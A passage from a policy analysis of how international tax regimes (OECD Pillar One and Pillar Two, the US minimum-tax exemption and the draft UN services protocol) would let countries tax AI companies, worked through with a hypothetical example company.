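The largest obstacle is the rule for bringing the treaty into force. At least thirty states must ratify it, and together they must hold at least 600 of roughly 1,000 points. A country's points depend on how many of the covered groups have their headquarters there. The United States has 486 points, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and Britain 49, while most countries have none. All countries other than the United States have a combined 513 points, so the treaty cannot take effect without American ratification.

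No other country has such a veto. Without China, the rest would still have about 900 points. The United States could also end the treaty later by withdrawing, because the treaty lapses if a withdrawal leaves the remaining members with fewer than 550 points. OECD Pillars (2023), a website on the OECD plan, notes that American ratification needs a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Few tax proposals could get that, least of all one that gives other countries a share of American companies' profits.

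The points rule exists because Amount A works only if home countries give up tax. Without the United States, companies could pay tax twice on the same profit. To deal with this, the treaty reduces a market country's share when a country that ought to give relief has not joined. If the example company's home country stayed out and was responsible for all the relief, Country M's $12.5 million would fall to zero. Removing the points rule would therefore not by itself let other countries tax American AI companies under this treaty.

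Governments missed their June 2024 deadline for a final agreement, according to the Tax Foundation. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump issued a memorandum disowning earlier US commitments to the OECD tax deal. Digital Policy Alert's *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A* treats the memorandum as the end of US participation in the treaty. In May 2026, Kenneth Kies, the US Treasury's assistant secretary for tax policy, called the digital tax plan "dead", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Has No Timetable for New Plan on Digital Taxes, Treasury Says* (2026).

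### The minimum tax and who collects it

Pillar Two has progressed further because each country can adopt it by passing its own law. The first countries began applying it in 2024. It covers groups with revenue of at least €750 million. If a group's tax rate in a country is below 15%, the group owes a "top-up tax" to make up the difference.

Suppose the example company moves $2 billion of its profit to a subsidiary in a country that taxes it at 5%. The subsidiary pays $100 million there. At 15% it would have paid $300 million, so the top-up tax is $200 million. (The actual rules exempt a small amount of profit to reflect the subsidiary's staff and equipment.)

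According to the accounting firm RSM, the subsidiary's country can claim this money first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule". If neither country does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

This order gives tax havens a good reason to raise their rates, because otherwise another government will collect the tax. It does much less for market countries. Since the example company has no staff or property in Country M, Country M gets none of the $200 million, no matter which other countries decline to collect it.

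### Section 899 and the exemption for American companies

The undertaxed profits rule could also have applied to profits that American companies earn at home. If tax breaks for research reduced the example company's rate in the United States to 12%, the shortfall on $8 billion of profit would be $240 million, and foreign governments could have claimed it. American politicians saw this as an attempt to override tax breaks that Congress had granted.

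In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a retaliatory measure, Section 899. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from countries with an undertaxed profits rule or a DST. The increase would have started at 5 percentage points and grown each year, up to a limit. A foreign investor who owed 15% on American dividends would have owed 20% in the first year. Investors and banks warned that the measure would drive foreign money out of the United States.

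In late June the other G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the UK) agreed to exempt American groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. In return, the Treasury asked Congress to drop Section 899, and Congress did. The threat worked partly because Congress was about to pass the bill and the other governments had only weeks to respond. They also gave up relatively little money, since some of the tax would have gone to havens or to the United States.

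The Inclusive Framework, the wider group of countries in the OECD talks, adopted the exemption on 5 January 2026. The official justification is that the United States already taxes its companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). This "side-by-side" arrangement is open to other countries with similar taxes, but RSM says only the United States qualified in January. It applies to financial years that begin in 2026 or later, and Grant Thornton says the full rules still apply to American groups for 2024 and 2025. These groups also still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad, according to EY (2026).

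An American AI company with a subsidiary in Ireland still pays at least 15% on its profit there, because Ireland has a domestic top-up tax. If the subsidiary is in a country without one, other governments can no longer collect the difference. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it generally adds all of a company's foreign profits together. If the example company earned $2 billion in a country that taxed it at 5% and $2 billion in one that taxed it at 25%, its average rate would be 15%, and it would normally owe no American minimum tax. Under the full Pillar Two rules, it would owe another $200 million on the profit taxed at 5%.

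The exemption is worth most to profitable companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. It makes little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic while they lose money, but it could become valuable if they make large profits abroad. Their foreign competitors would not be exempt once they were large enough for Pillar Two to apply.

The New York Times reported that American companies had already avoided about $40 billion in tax because of the decision, according to Semafor. Rebecca Burch, the Treasury official in charge of international tax, replied that articles based on companies' financial reports "do not represent the full picture". She described the arrangement as a way for two systems to coexist, because Congress had never adopted Pillar Two.

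Milin and Georges call the result fragmented and flawed in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, but prefer it to abandoning the minimum tax. That seems right, because much of the minimum tax's effect on havens comes from domestic top-up taxes, which still apply to American companies. But some havens introduced those taxes because another country would otherwise have collected the money. That is no longer true for American groups, so havens with mostly American investors have less reason to keep the taxes.

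The OECD plans to reassess the arrangement in 2029. Kies dismissed this as a "face-saving" step and wants to make the exemption permanent. Bloomberg Law's *US Is Closely Watching Global Minimum Tax ‘Integrity Guidance’* (2026) reports that he is also wary of planned OECD guidance on the integrity of the minimum tax, after American businesses warned that other countries might use the guidance to go back on the deal.

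### A higher minimum and a larger share

The Windfall Trust proposes a progressive global corporate tax that builds on both pillars. It would raise the share of residual profit that goes to market countries from 25% to 30%, 40% or 50%, and the minimum tax rate from 15% to perhaps 25%. Because 25% is above the normal corporate tax rate in most countries, the largest multinationals would pay a higher rate than local businesses. Each country could still choose its own rates for smaller companies.

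With a 50% share, $2 billion of the example company's profit would go to market countries. Country M could tax $100 million of that and collect $25 million, twice as much as under the OECD's version but less than half of what a 3% tax on all the company's sales would raise. The comparison would change if AI companies became much more profitable.

| Example company's margin | Country M's tax with a 25% share | Country M's tax with a 50% share | 3% tax on all sales |
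|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | $0 | $0 | $60 million |
| 20% | $12.5 million | $25 million | $60 million |
| 40% | $37.5 million | $75 million | $60 million |
| 60% | $62.5 million | $125 million | $60 million |

Amount A would raise more than the sales tax once the company's margin passed 58%, or 34% if the share of profit reallocated were 50%. A country should therefore prefer a larger share of Amount A if it expects AI to produce enormous profits, and a tax on sales if it expects competition to keep margins low.

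The higher minimum rate would raise no revenue for Country M. If the example company paid 21% at home, a 25% minimum would add $320 million to its tax bill. The home country would have the first claim to that money. If it chose not to collect it, countries where the company had staff or property could do so instead.

The Trust's ballpark estimate is that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year in additional revenue. It compares this with an OECD estimate that the 15% minimum would raise $155 billion to $190 billion. It also cites EU Tax Observatory research, which found that a joint increase from 15% to 21% would roughly double the EU's yearly revenue from the minimum tax, from about €80 billion to nearly €170 billion. These figures make $400 billion plausible if every major country takes part and companies do not change their behaviour much. The revenue would be considerably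 lower if American groups kept their exemption.

The Trust compares its estimate with the roughly $500 billion a year that developing countries need to deal with climate change. The comparison is a little misleading because most of the money would go to countries where companies have their headquarters or report their profits. Richer governments would have to pass the money on to help developing countries on that scale.

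A higher minimum rate would also apply to ordinary profits, not only exceptional ones. Pillar Two covers any group with enough revenue, so a supermarket chain with a 2% margin would face the same 25% rate as a chip maker with a 60% margin. Limiting the higher rate to very profitable groups would fix this but give companies a reason to split up. The Trust acknowledges that problem and expects complicated legal disputes. It also acknowledges that many economists consider corporate taxes more harmful to growth than personal income taxes.

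The paper's strongest doubts about its proposal are political. It predicts that tax experts will be deeply sceptical, "and rightfully so", because the existing plan has stalled and countries tend to treat taxing rights as a zero-sum contest. It presents the proposal as a long-term strategy and argues that a severe recession caused by AI could make governments consider ideas that now seem impossible, as the pandemic did with direct payments to citizens. But such a recession could also make home countries less willing to share revenue, because every government would need money. The higher minimum rate would probably be easier to agree on than the larger share, because it lets home countries keep more revenue.

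### Whether the new talks should cover AI

The Inclusive Framework has resumed discussing the digital economy, but it is starting afresh instead of reviving Amount A, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* (2026). Benjamin Angel, the European Commission's director for direct tax, said in January 2026 that all the countries involved were still willing to talk but that the design would probably change (Bloomberg Tax, *EU Sees Reopened OECD Digital Tax Talks Departing From Old Plan*, 2026). In May the G7 finance ministers asked for a progress report by the end of the year. They hoped that by then countries would have a "shared understanding" of the problems the digital economy causes for international tax.

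In March, Burch urged negotiators to "slow down" and ask whether they should tax digital companies at all. She warned that the United States would not adopt any agreement made without its consent, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Global Digital Tax Talks Must ‘Slow Down,’ US Official Says* (2026). She has since said that any solution must be based on evidence. A commentary in Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2026) replied that countries already have evidence of American technology companies' presence in foreign markets, and that the real dispute is over whether Washington will accept other countries' claims to those companies' profits. Delay favours the United States because it collects most of the tax under the existing rules.

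On 23 June, Burch argued that AI does not belong in the talks. She understood the wish to include it, but thought adding it would be "the straw that broke the camel's back", because negotiators would never finish defining the problem (Bloomberg Law's *AI Has No Place in Global Digital Tax Talks, US Official Says* (2026)). Her objection is reasonable if the aim is a special tax on AI, since legislators in a single country already struggle to define a token or an AI company, and more than 140 governments would find it harder.

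A general formula such as Amount A applies to any group with enough revenue and profit, so a country can tax an AI company's profit without having to define "AI company". Negotiators would still have to settle some practical questions, such as how to divide a sale among countries when a bank in London buys access to a model and its staff in thirty countries use it. But cloud computing and ordinary business software already raise the same question.

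Leaving AI out could also make a new agreement obsolete. Negotiators spent years on rules for online advertising and marketplaces, and new rules could easily take as long. If customers meanwhile switch from search engines to paid chatbots, rules that cover only the older services will apply to a shrinking share of the profits. An OECD official at the conference where Burch spoke proposed that negotiators begin by studying how new business models fit the existing tax system, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026). They would need to look at AI to do that properly. A reasonable compromise would include AI companies in the analysis and in any general formula, but leave special AI taxes out of the talks.

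The countries in the talks have asked the OECD for a plan to continue its work on the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. They have not yet agreed on what is wrong with the current rules, and many developing countries have turned to the United Nations instead.

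## The UN draft treaty on taxing cross-border services

Every country has one vote at the United Nations, so developing countries can outvote the rich countries that dominate the OECD. They have used that majority to start work on the UN services protocol, a treaty that would let Country M tax the example company even if the company has no office there. The current draft covers nearly everything an AI developer sells, but it leaves the tax rates blank. It also does not settle whether the protocol would override existing tax treaties, which now stop Country M from taxing the company's profit.

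### How the talks moved to the UN

The African Group, which represents 54 countries, began the process in 2022 by proposing a resolution to discuss tax cooperation at the UN. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote. The group then proposed a treaty, and a committee backed the proposal by 125 votes to 48 in November 2023. The United States, Britain, Japan and all EU members voted against it.

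In December 2024 the Assembly approved the mandate for the talks by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the UK and the US voted against. EU members abstained this time and have since taken part in the talks.

The United States walked out of the talks on 3 February 2025, at the start of the first meeting, two weeks after President Trump disowned the OECD tax deal. Its delegate argued that the goals of the talks conflicted with American priorities and that the result would restrict countries' freedom to set their own taxes. He invited other countries to leave too, but none did.

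The remaining countries are negotiating a framework convention of general commitments and two protocols with detailed rules, one on services and one on tax disputes. The draft convention would base a fair division of taxing rights on each country's "real economic contribution", according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). A country's markets, users and data would count towards that contribution even if a company had no physical presence there. This commitment is too general for any government to collect tax under it, so Country M's gain depends on the services protocol.

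### What the draft would let a country tax

The UN published the first complete draft on 20 July 2026. The Next Web's *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants* describes an earlier text from May that had already leaked. The July draft has separate rules for automated digital services, insurance premiums and all other services. It leaves out international shipping and air transport.

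For each kind of service, a country could tax the gross payment up to a maximum rate, even if the seller had no office there. The seller could choose a tax on its net profit instead. Its home country could still tax the same income but would have to give a credit for the foreign tax.

A country needs some connection to a service before it can tax the income from it. In the UN's existing model treaty, that connection is mostly the payer's residence. The draft adds several others, according to ICTD, a research centre that studies tax in developing countries.

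| Kind of service | What could connect it to a country |
|---|---|
| Automated digital services | The consumer is resident there, end users are there, or users generate data there |
| Other services | The seller performs the work there, the consumer is resident there, the payer is resident there, or the payer can deduct the payment from taxable profit there |

Under a separate rule, when a company's employees or agents do business in a country, that country could tax the profit from their work at its normal corporate rate, however short their stay. The UN model treaty usually requires a fixed place of business or about six months of services before a country can tax such profit.

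Several of the most important provisions are missing or unfinished.

| Provision | What the July draft contains |
|---|---|
| Maximum rates on gross payments | Empty brackets |
| Method of calculating net profit | A "reasonable allocation", with no formula |
| Effect on existing tax treaties | A placeholder |
| Number of countries that must ratify | Not yet decided |
| Minimum sales before a country can tax | None |
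| Meaning of "consumer", "end user" and "user data" | No definitions |

It is unclear whether all members would agree on one maximum rate for each kind of service or each pair of countries would negotiate its own. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, argues in *Inputs on Workstream II on Taxation of Services* (2026) for putting the rates in the protocol. This would protect small countries from having to bargain with larger ones over each rate.

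### Article 12B, the forerunner

The draft's rules on digital services grew out of Article 12B of the UN model treaty. A UN committee of tax experts approved the article in April 2021, while governments were still negotiating Pillar One. *First to finish*, an account by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, credits the committee with finishing before the OECD. But the article has no effect until two countries put it into a treaty.

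Article 12B lets the customer's country tax gross payments for automated digital services at a rate the two countries agree on. If the company prefers to pay tax on its net profit, the calculation is:

Taxable profit = 30% × profit margin × revenue from the country

The example company has a 20% profit margin and sells $2 billion of services in Country M, which gives $400 million of profit. Country M taxes 30% of that profit, or $120 million, at a 25% rate and collects $30 million. It would collect only $12.5 million under Pillar One's Amount A, mainly because Amount A exempts profit up to 10% of revenue.

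The formula is simple because nobody has to work out the company's actual profit in Country M. If the company belongs to a group with a higher margin, the group's margin applies. The 30% share is a political compromise and does not measure what customers contribute.

The July draft drops the formula. A company that chose net taxation would owe tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profit from the "relevant business activity". The allocation would take into account how much of the company's revenue came from the country. Country M could argue that because it accounts for 5% of the sales, it should be allocated 5% of the profit, or $400 million, and claim $100 million in tax. The company could reply that its researchers and computers at home produced nearly all the value. If it persuaded Country M that only $40 million of the profit should be allocated there, it would owe $10 million.

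At the August session in New York, Kenya warned that multinationals would use the phrase to argue that profit belongs wherever they keep their patents or senior staff. France called the wording unworkable, and Switzerland called it unpredictable. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Comments on the Co-Lead's Draft Protocol on the Taxation of Income* (2026), written for an association of large American companies, supports net taxation but considers this version too undeveloped to judge.

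ICTD points out that a vague rule could suit a country whose tax office lacks the staff for a complicated one. But it would also favour whichever side could afford a longer dispute, which would usually not be Country M's tax office. The South Centre would instead build on the Article 12B formula and settle details such as how to treat losses, which looks like the most practical fix.

### Two ways to shrink the net tax

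ICTD found two loopholes in the net option. One is that the draft refers to the profit of the company that provides the service, not the profit of its whole group. Suppose the example company sells to Country M through a subsidiary in another country, and the subsidiary pays the parent so much to use its models that it keeps only 3% of sales as profit. The subsidiary's profit on the $2 billion in sales would be $60 million. Even if Country M could tax all of that profit, it would collect $15 million, half of what it would collect under Article 12B.

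The other loophole in the current draft is that a company could send a few employees to Country M and then owe tax there only on the profit from their work. If three salespeople accounted for $1 million of profit, Country M would collect $250,000. ICTD doubts that the drafters intended this, and clearer wording could prevent it.

In its *Submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026), Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax avoidance, asks negotiators to use the whole group's profitability. It also points out that the gross tax would be a maximum, because a company would choose net taxation whenever that was cheaper.

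The maximum rate remains an open question. *Submission related to Workstream 1* (Latif, 2026) proposed up to 5% for automated digital services and 12% for professional services. At 5%, the gross tax on the example company would be $100 million, so it would choose to pay $30 million under a formula like Article 12B's. It would prefer the gross tax only if its margin rose above 67%. The formula would therefore determine what Country M collected from most AI companies. But if negotiators set the gross rate at 1%, the company would choose the gross tax and pay $20 million, and the formula would not affect its bill.

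| Method | Profitable year | Loss-making year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross withholding tax at 5% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Article 12B's net formula | $30 million | $0 |
| "Reasonable allocation", as Country M might argue | $100 million | $0 |
| "Reasonable allocation", as the company might argue | $10 million | $0 |

In the loss-making year, the company would owe $100 million if taxed on a gross basis, despite losing $8 billion. If it could choose to be taxed on net income instead, it would owe nothing, and Country M would collect no more revenue than it does today. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would probably choose the net option for as long as they lose money.

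### Whether the draft covers AI

The draft takes its definition of automated digital services from Article 12B. The UN (2023) text of that article covers any service on the internet or another electronic network "requiring minimal human involvement from the service provider". Its examples include search engines, social media, online advertising, cloud computing and digital content. The July draft has a similar list, and neither list mentions AI.

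A chatbot subscription almost certainly meets the definition, because the service is delivered over the internet and no employee has to act when a customer asks a question. Software developers' access to a model works the same way. Thousands of people may have helped build and train the model, but that cannot disqualify the service, since search engines and social networks are on the list and also take thousands of people to build.

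The African Group nevertheless wants to change "minimal" to "no or minimal" human involvement. A lawyer could argue that "minimal" means at least a little, so a fully autonomous AI system would fall outside the definition. A court would probably reject that reading, but adding "no or" would rule it out and has no downside.

The African Group and Russia also asked negotiators to add AI services to the list. Kenya wanted a general phrase at the end to cover any online service the list does not mention, and the South Centre suggested something similar. Tax Justice Network thinks the definition already covers AI services but would name them anyway, in case countries interpret it differently. The United Arab Emirates urged caution because it found the definition exceptionally broad, and it objected that the draft has no minimum level of sales.

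Human involvement matters more when people and AI work together. Suppose an AI company reviews contracts for a bank and has its own lawyers check each result. According to Regfollower, a tax news service, the commentary on Article 12B excludes customised services by professionals from that article. If the protocol followed the commentary, the contract review would come under the rules for other services. Those rules cover "any payment in consideration for any service", apart from employees' pay, so the bank's country could probably still tax the payment.

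How a service is classified could affect its tax rate. At Latif's proposed rates, a $10 million contract would carry a maximum tax of $500,000 as an automated service and $1.2 million as a professional one. An AI company might then remove the lawyers from the process, or bill for their work separately. Negotiators could avoid this by setting similar rates for both kinds of service.

A licence to run a model on the customer's own computers is harder to classify. The payment may be a royalty (a fee for using intellectual property), and the draft excludes royalties from automated digital services. The National Foreign Trade Council noticed that no other article deals with royalties, so the payment might fall under the rules for other services. The council doubts that the drafters intended this.

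Free chatbots cause a different problem, because if people in Country M use one without paying, there is no payment on which to withhold tax. The company may earn money by showing them advertisements bought by businesses elsewhere, or use their conversations to improve its models. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *Contribution conjointe de la société civile et des syndicats* (2026), a submission on behalf of more than 130 campaign groups and unions, argues that a gross tax fails in such cases. It proposes letting countries tax any company with a significant economic presence, which they could judge by its number of active users or the amount of data it collects.

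That would help Country M only if the rules also put a value on the users, and the draft has no guidance on how to value a conversation. Advertising revenue is easier to allocate because a country can use its share of the people who saw the advertisements, as digital services taxes (DSTs) already do.

### Gross payments or net profit

African countries say a tax on gross payments is a practical necessity, because checking a foreign company's profit requires its accounts and people who can read them. Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland, France, Belgium, Norway, Japan and the United Arab Emirates were sceptical of the draft's reliance on gross taxation. They worried that it would tax companies too heavily, discourage investment and raise prices.

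The National Foreign Trade Council opposes gross withholding at any rate because it takes money even from companies that make no profit. It adds that the foreign tax credit often does not cover the whole tax. At a 5% rate, the example company pays Country M $100 million, but its home country charges only $84 million on the profit from those sales. The credit is capped at that amount, so the company bears the other $16 million. In a year when it makes a loss, it owes no home tax to set the credit against, and the draft does not let it carry the credit forward.

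This objection is valid for gross taxation, but the option of net taxation resolves much of it. ICTD also wants more generous credit rules, such as letting companies use excess credits in a later year. That would reduce home countries' revenue, which may be why negotiators have not offered it.

Business groups also rely on a study that the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned from the consultancy Oxford Economics. Oxford Economics examined Article 12AA, the UN model's new rule on service fees, and concluded that developing countries would lose as much tax revenue through weaker trade, investment and growth as they would gain from the rule. Canada, Switzerland and Italy cited the study in the February talks. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention*, a running record of the negotiations, quotes José Antonio Ocampo, a former Colombian finance minister, who called the analysis flawed.

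Both sides have an interest in the answer. The study is also weak evidence about AI, because Article 12AA applies to fees for services in general, from engineering to management advice, and raising the cost of those may hurt local industry more than raising the cost of chatbots. Its warning about prices is more convincing, because there is evidence that customers have paid much of the cost of DSTs.

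The official leading the services talks pointed out that some opponents of gross taxation charge DSTs, which have the same economic effect. Austria acknowledged that its DST gives companies no option to be taxed on net income instead. These governments can still prefer a treaty that improves on their current taxes, but their DSTs weaken any argument that a gross tax is unacceptable in principle.

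### When several countries claim the same income

A bank with its head office in Country C might pay an AI developer $100 million for a service that its staff in Country B use. Both countries could claim the right to tax the income, Country C because the customer is resident there and Country B because the users are there. If each withheld 5%, the developer would pay $10 million in tax, which is half its profit at a 20% margin.

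The draft seems to prevent this by ranking the connections. For automated digital services, the consumer's residence comes first, then the location of end users, and then the origin of user data. If the bank counts as the consumer, Country C gets all the tax and Country B gets none. But countries disagree about whether the ranking lets only one country tax, because each might decide for itself that its own condition applies.

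Norway and Switzerland warned that a ranking that works between two countries could fail among many. Spain and Britain shared the concern but, like Japan and the United Arab Emirates, wanted only one country to have the right to tax at source. The National Foreign Trade Council also wants a single test. It argues that sellers often lack the information to apply the current one, and that small sales should be exempt because compliance could cost more than the tax.

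Large AI companies can probably manage, since companies that pay DSTs already estimate where their users are. The argument is stronger for a small software firm with a few customers in each of fifty countries. A minimum sales threshold would help that firm with little loss of revenue and would also meet the Emirates' objection.

Campaigners object to having a single winner. Global Alliance for Tax Justice argues that a strict ranking could cancel legitimate claims, and Tax Justice Network wants every country that contributes to receive a share. Both favour dividing net profit by formula. If the formula gave half the weight to the customer's residence and half to the users' location, Countries B and C would each tax $10 million of the developer's $20 million profit, and no profit would be taxed twice at source. A formula is fairer than the ranking, but more than a hundred governments would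 have to agree on the weights.

### Bringing digital services taxes under the treaty

Digital services taxes (DSTs) usually fall outside tax treaties. The draft would end this by covering any tax with an economic effect similar to that of an income tax on services. It mentions DSTs, equalisation levies like India's former tax, and excise taxes. The draft would not cover VAT.

The change would limit Country M as well as help it. Its 3% DST, if it covered all AI sales, would raise $60 million from the example company. Under the protocol, that tax would have to fit within the maximum gross rate, and the company could probably choose net taxation and pay $30 million instead. The home country would have to credit the tax, so the company would have less reason to raise its prices. A token tax on foreign sellers might also be subject to the limits, because the draft classifies taxes by what they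 do, not by their names.

Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria support naming digital services taxes (DSTs) in the protocol. France and Spain see a legal difficulty because their courts have classed their DSTs as indirect taxes. The National Foreign Trade Council wants the protocol to cover only conventional income taxes. It points out that many countries, including the United States, do not give credits for other taxes, so they could not keep a promise to credit them without changing their laws.

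Leaving DSTs out of the protocol would be simpler, but a country could then tax the same sale twice, with a withholding tax under the protocol and a DST outside it. Companies would gain little from the treaty's limits if countries could avoid them by renaming a tax. The South Centre would include DSTs but leave out excise taxes, which most governments regard as taxes on consumption. Tax Justice Network would keep the wide definition and let members exclude particular taxes later, such as those meant to discourage gambling.

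### The treaties already in force

The draft has a placeholder where it should explain what happens when two members already have a tax treaty. Whether Country M could use its new right against the example company depends on what that missing text says.

ICTD calculates that existing treaties cover 81% of the world's cross-border services imports by value. The average country has treaties for only 43% of its services imports, because the largest importers tend to have the most treaties. (The figures include transport, which the draft leaves out.)

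| Countries | Average country's services imports under tax treaties | Whole group's services imports under tax treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 12% | 11% |
| Lower middle income | 35% | 76% |
| Upper middle income | 42% | 78% |
| High income | 59% | 83% |

A protocol that applied only where no treaty exists would therefore miss most of the trade. It would matter most to low-income countries, but they can often tax foreign sellers under their own laws already. The protocol would limit that tax in exchange for a credit in the seller's home country. ICTD expects some of these countries to hesitate for that reason.

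European governments want each country to decide which of its treaties the protocol changes. They cite a multilateral OECD treaty that amends an existing tax treaty only if both countries have listed it. Supporters see this as a way to protect legal certainty and sovereignty. The disadvantage for Country M is that the home country could join the protocol but leave its treaty with Country M off the list.

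The Tax Justice Network wants the protocol to override conflicting treaties automatically. It warns that countries that export services would otherwise keep the treaties that suit them and still benefit from the protocol's limits elsewhere. The South Centre also prefers an automatic override. As a fallback, it suggests requiring countries to renegotiate their treaties by a deadline, with one UN agreement that could amend many treaties at once.

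Speed matters because there are more than 3,000 of these treaties. A country with 60 treaties that renegotiated three a year would need twenty years to finish. The draft framework convention would require a member to negotiate in good faith when another asks, but it could not force the two to agree. Brazil describes this as a duty to make best efforts. Even so, Germany, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and others objected to that part of the text, and several countries wanted it deleted or largely rewritten.

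The National Foreign Trade Council says its most serious structural concern is how the protocol would relate to existing treaties, and it asks negotiators to publish the missing rule on this before they finish the protocol. The request is fair because neither companies nor governments can estimate the protocol's effect without that rule. The council also defends treaties in general because they prevent double taxation and make trade more predictable. Developing countries could accept this argument and still object to the terms of particular treaties.

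An automatic override would bind only the countries that join. If the example company is American and Country M has a treaty with the United States, that treaty would still protect the company, because the United States would not have agreed to change it. If an American group sold to Country M through a subsidiary in, say, Ireland, and Ireland joined, Country M might be able to tax those sales under the protocol. But the group could avoid the tax by selling from the United States instead.

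The American withdrawal therefore removes much of the protocol's direct effect on AI companies, since most leading AI companies are American. The protocol could still affect those from other countries, and it could set a standard that the United States might later face in negotiations.

### Optional membership and majority votes

Under the mandate for the talks, a country can join the convention without joining a protocol. European governments want more choice, including over whether the protocol changes a particular treaty. The African Group and India reject choice over the main taxing rights. The South Centre takes a similar position and would allow exceptions only for secondary matters such as deadlines and some rates. The July draft is stricter and allows no reservations, which are formal exceptions a country declares when it joins a treaty.

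Tanzania warned in the parallel debate on the convention that optional protocols with optional provisions would lead to optional tax cooperation. Malaysia replied, in effect, that banning exceptions could keep countries out. Both concerns are reasonable, because a strict protocol could have few members that export services, and a flexible one could change very little even with many members.

The voting rules make this trade-off harder. Negotiators try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a simple majority can decide the text of the protocol. In August the official leading the talks reminded European delegates that a handful of OECD countries were not a majority. Belgium's delegate answered that dissenting countries had no reason to contribute if others would outvote them, and a few European delegations stayed away from the talks for part of an afternoon.

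The Europeans were angry that the official had dropped a draft they supported. The African Group was unhappy too, because she had not adopted its draft either. Switzerland's delegate said the July text lacked majority support, which Tax Justice Network considered fairly accurate.

Majority voting stops a few rich countries from blocking the protocol, as the United States can block Amount A. But a majority cannot make an AI company's home country ratify the protocol, change its treaties or give credits for foreign taxes. Developing countries could therefore win every vote and still collect little revenue from companies whose home countries do not join. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) judged the August session an important procedural gain for Africa but not a breakthrough on substance.

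### Nairobi and the 2027 deadline

Governments met again in Nairobi on 30 November for a session due to end on 10 December. Negotiators had released a revised draft of the framework convention on 16 November, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. In *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), EY had also expected revised protocols, but no new draft of the services protocol seems to have appeared by the end of the session's first week.

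That week's published summaries dealt with the convention. On the fourth and fifth days, delegates discussed harmful tax practices, tax disputes and the exchange of information between tax authorities. They disagreed over the OECD's role, as they had in August. Norway, Britain and Germany argued that an agreement already provides for cooperation between tax authorities. Kenya replied that existing standards should adapt to the UN convention, not the reverse.

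Ireland closed the week with a statement for all 27 EU members, which Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) summarises. The EU wants optional protocols, decisions with broad support, and a convention that adds to existing rules. It also insists that countries should have to change their existing commitments only if they explicitly agree. If the services protocol followed that principle, it could not override a treaty without the home country's consent.

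Negotiators have three more sessions in 2027 to fill in the rates, choose a method for calculating net profit and decide what happens to existing treaties. They must then submit the convention and both protocols to the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Even if they meet that deadline, governments must still sign and ratify the services protocol, so Country M is unlikely to collect any tax under it before 2028.

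## Which states would have to join, and what could bring them in

Developing countries can outvote the United States at the UN, but they cannot make it give up tax on its companies' profits. A tax on sales to local customers would not require it to do so, so which countries must join depends on the tax's design. A country's reasons for joining or staying out depend on whether it is home to AI companies, hosts their data centres or mainly buys their services.

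### What four kinds of country would gain and lose

Suppose the example company is American and makes 60% of its sales, or $24 billion, in other countries. Those countries all tax AI sales to their residents at 3%. The company absorbs the tax and deducts it from its taxable profit at home. A smaller Chinese developer sells $1 billion abroad, and neither company sells in the other's home country. Country H, which hosts many data centres, buys $800 million of the example company's services. Country M buys $2 billion and exports $10 billion of goods a year to the United States.

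| Country | New revenue a year | Revenue lost as a home country | Other possible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $0 | $151 million | Its company pays $569 million more tax in total |
| China | $0 | $7.5 million | Its company pays $22.5 million more tax in total |
| Country H | $24 million | $0 | $28 million a year for each data-centre complex that goes elsewhere |
| Country M | $60 million | $0 | $100 million a year if the US puts a 10% tariff on its goods |

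The figure for Country H is the yearly property tax on a typical three-building complex near Atlanta. It comes from Georgia DOAA's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), the state auditor's summary of a university study. The figure for Country M assumes that its exporters bear a tenth of the tariff.

The United States can only lose from these foreign taxes, but it would lose slightly less under a treaty that shared profits. Under Pillar One's formula, other countries could tax $600 million of the example company's profit. The US Treasury would lose $126 million instead of $151 million, and at a foreign rate of 25% the company's total tax would rise by only $24 million. The United States therefore has a reason to join such a treaty if many countries are going to tax AI sales anyway, but not if tariff threats are enough to stop them. A government that wanted to tax AI heavily at home might also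 want other countries to do the same, so that companies had less to gain by leaving.

China has little at stake so far. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so it has few American AI sales to tax, and Chinese developers give away many of their best models. China's interests will move closer to American ones if its companies start to earn large sums abroad. American negotiators would probably insist that any tax cover Chinese companies too, because exempting them would help American companies' main rivals.

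A tax on local sales does not make data centres in Country H more expensive to run. But an AI company could threaten to build its next complex elsewhere, and losing one complex would cost Country H more than the tax raises.

Country M has the most to gain. On these assumptions, the tax is worth having if the chance of a 10% tariff is below 60%, or the chance of a 25% tariff is below 24%.

Many market countries also want a bigger say in the rules. *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax* (Fabricius, 2026) reports that Logan Wort, a former head of the African Tax Administration Forum, wants to move rule-making to the UN from the OECD talks, where African countries "had a seat and no vote". But Wort thinks tax officials in Lagos or Nairobi would gain more from the services protocol than from all the convention's language about fairness.

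### When the home country has to agree

A country can tax what its residents buy without other countries' agreement. It needs help from the company's home country when a treaty blocks the tax, or when the company would otherwise pay tax twice on the same profit.

| Design | Does the home country have to agree? |
|---|---|
| Tax on AI sales or tokens, charged where the customer is | No |
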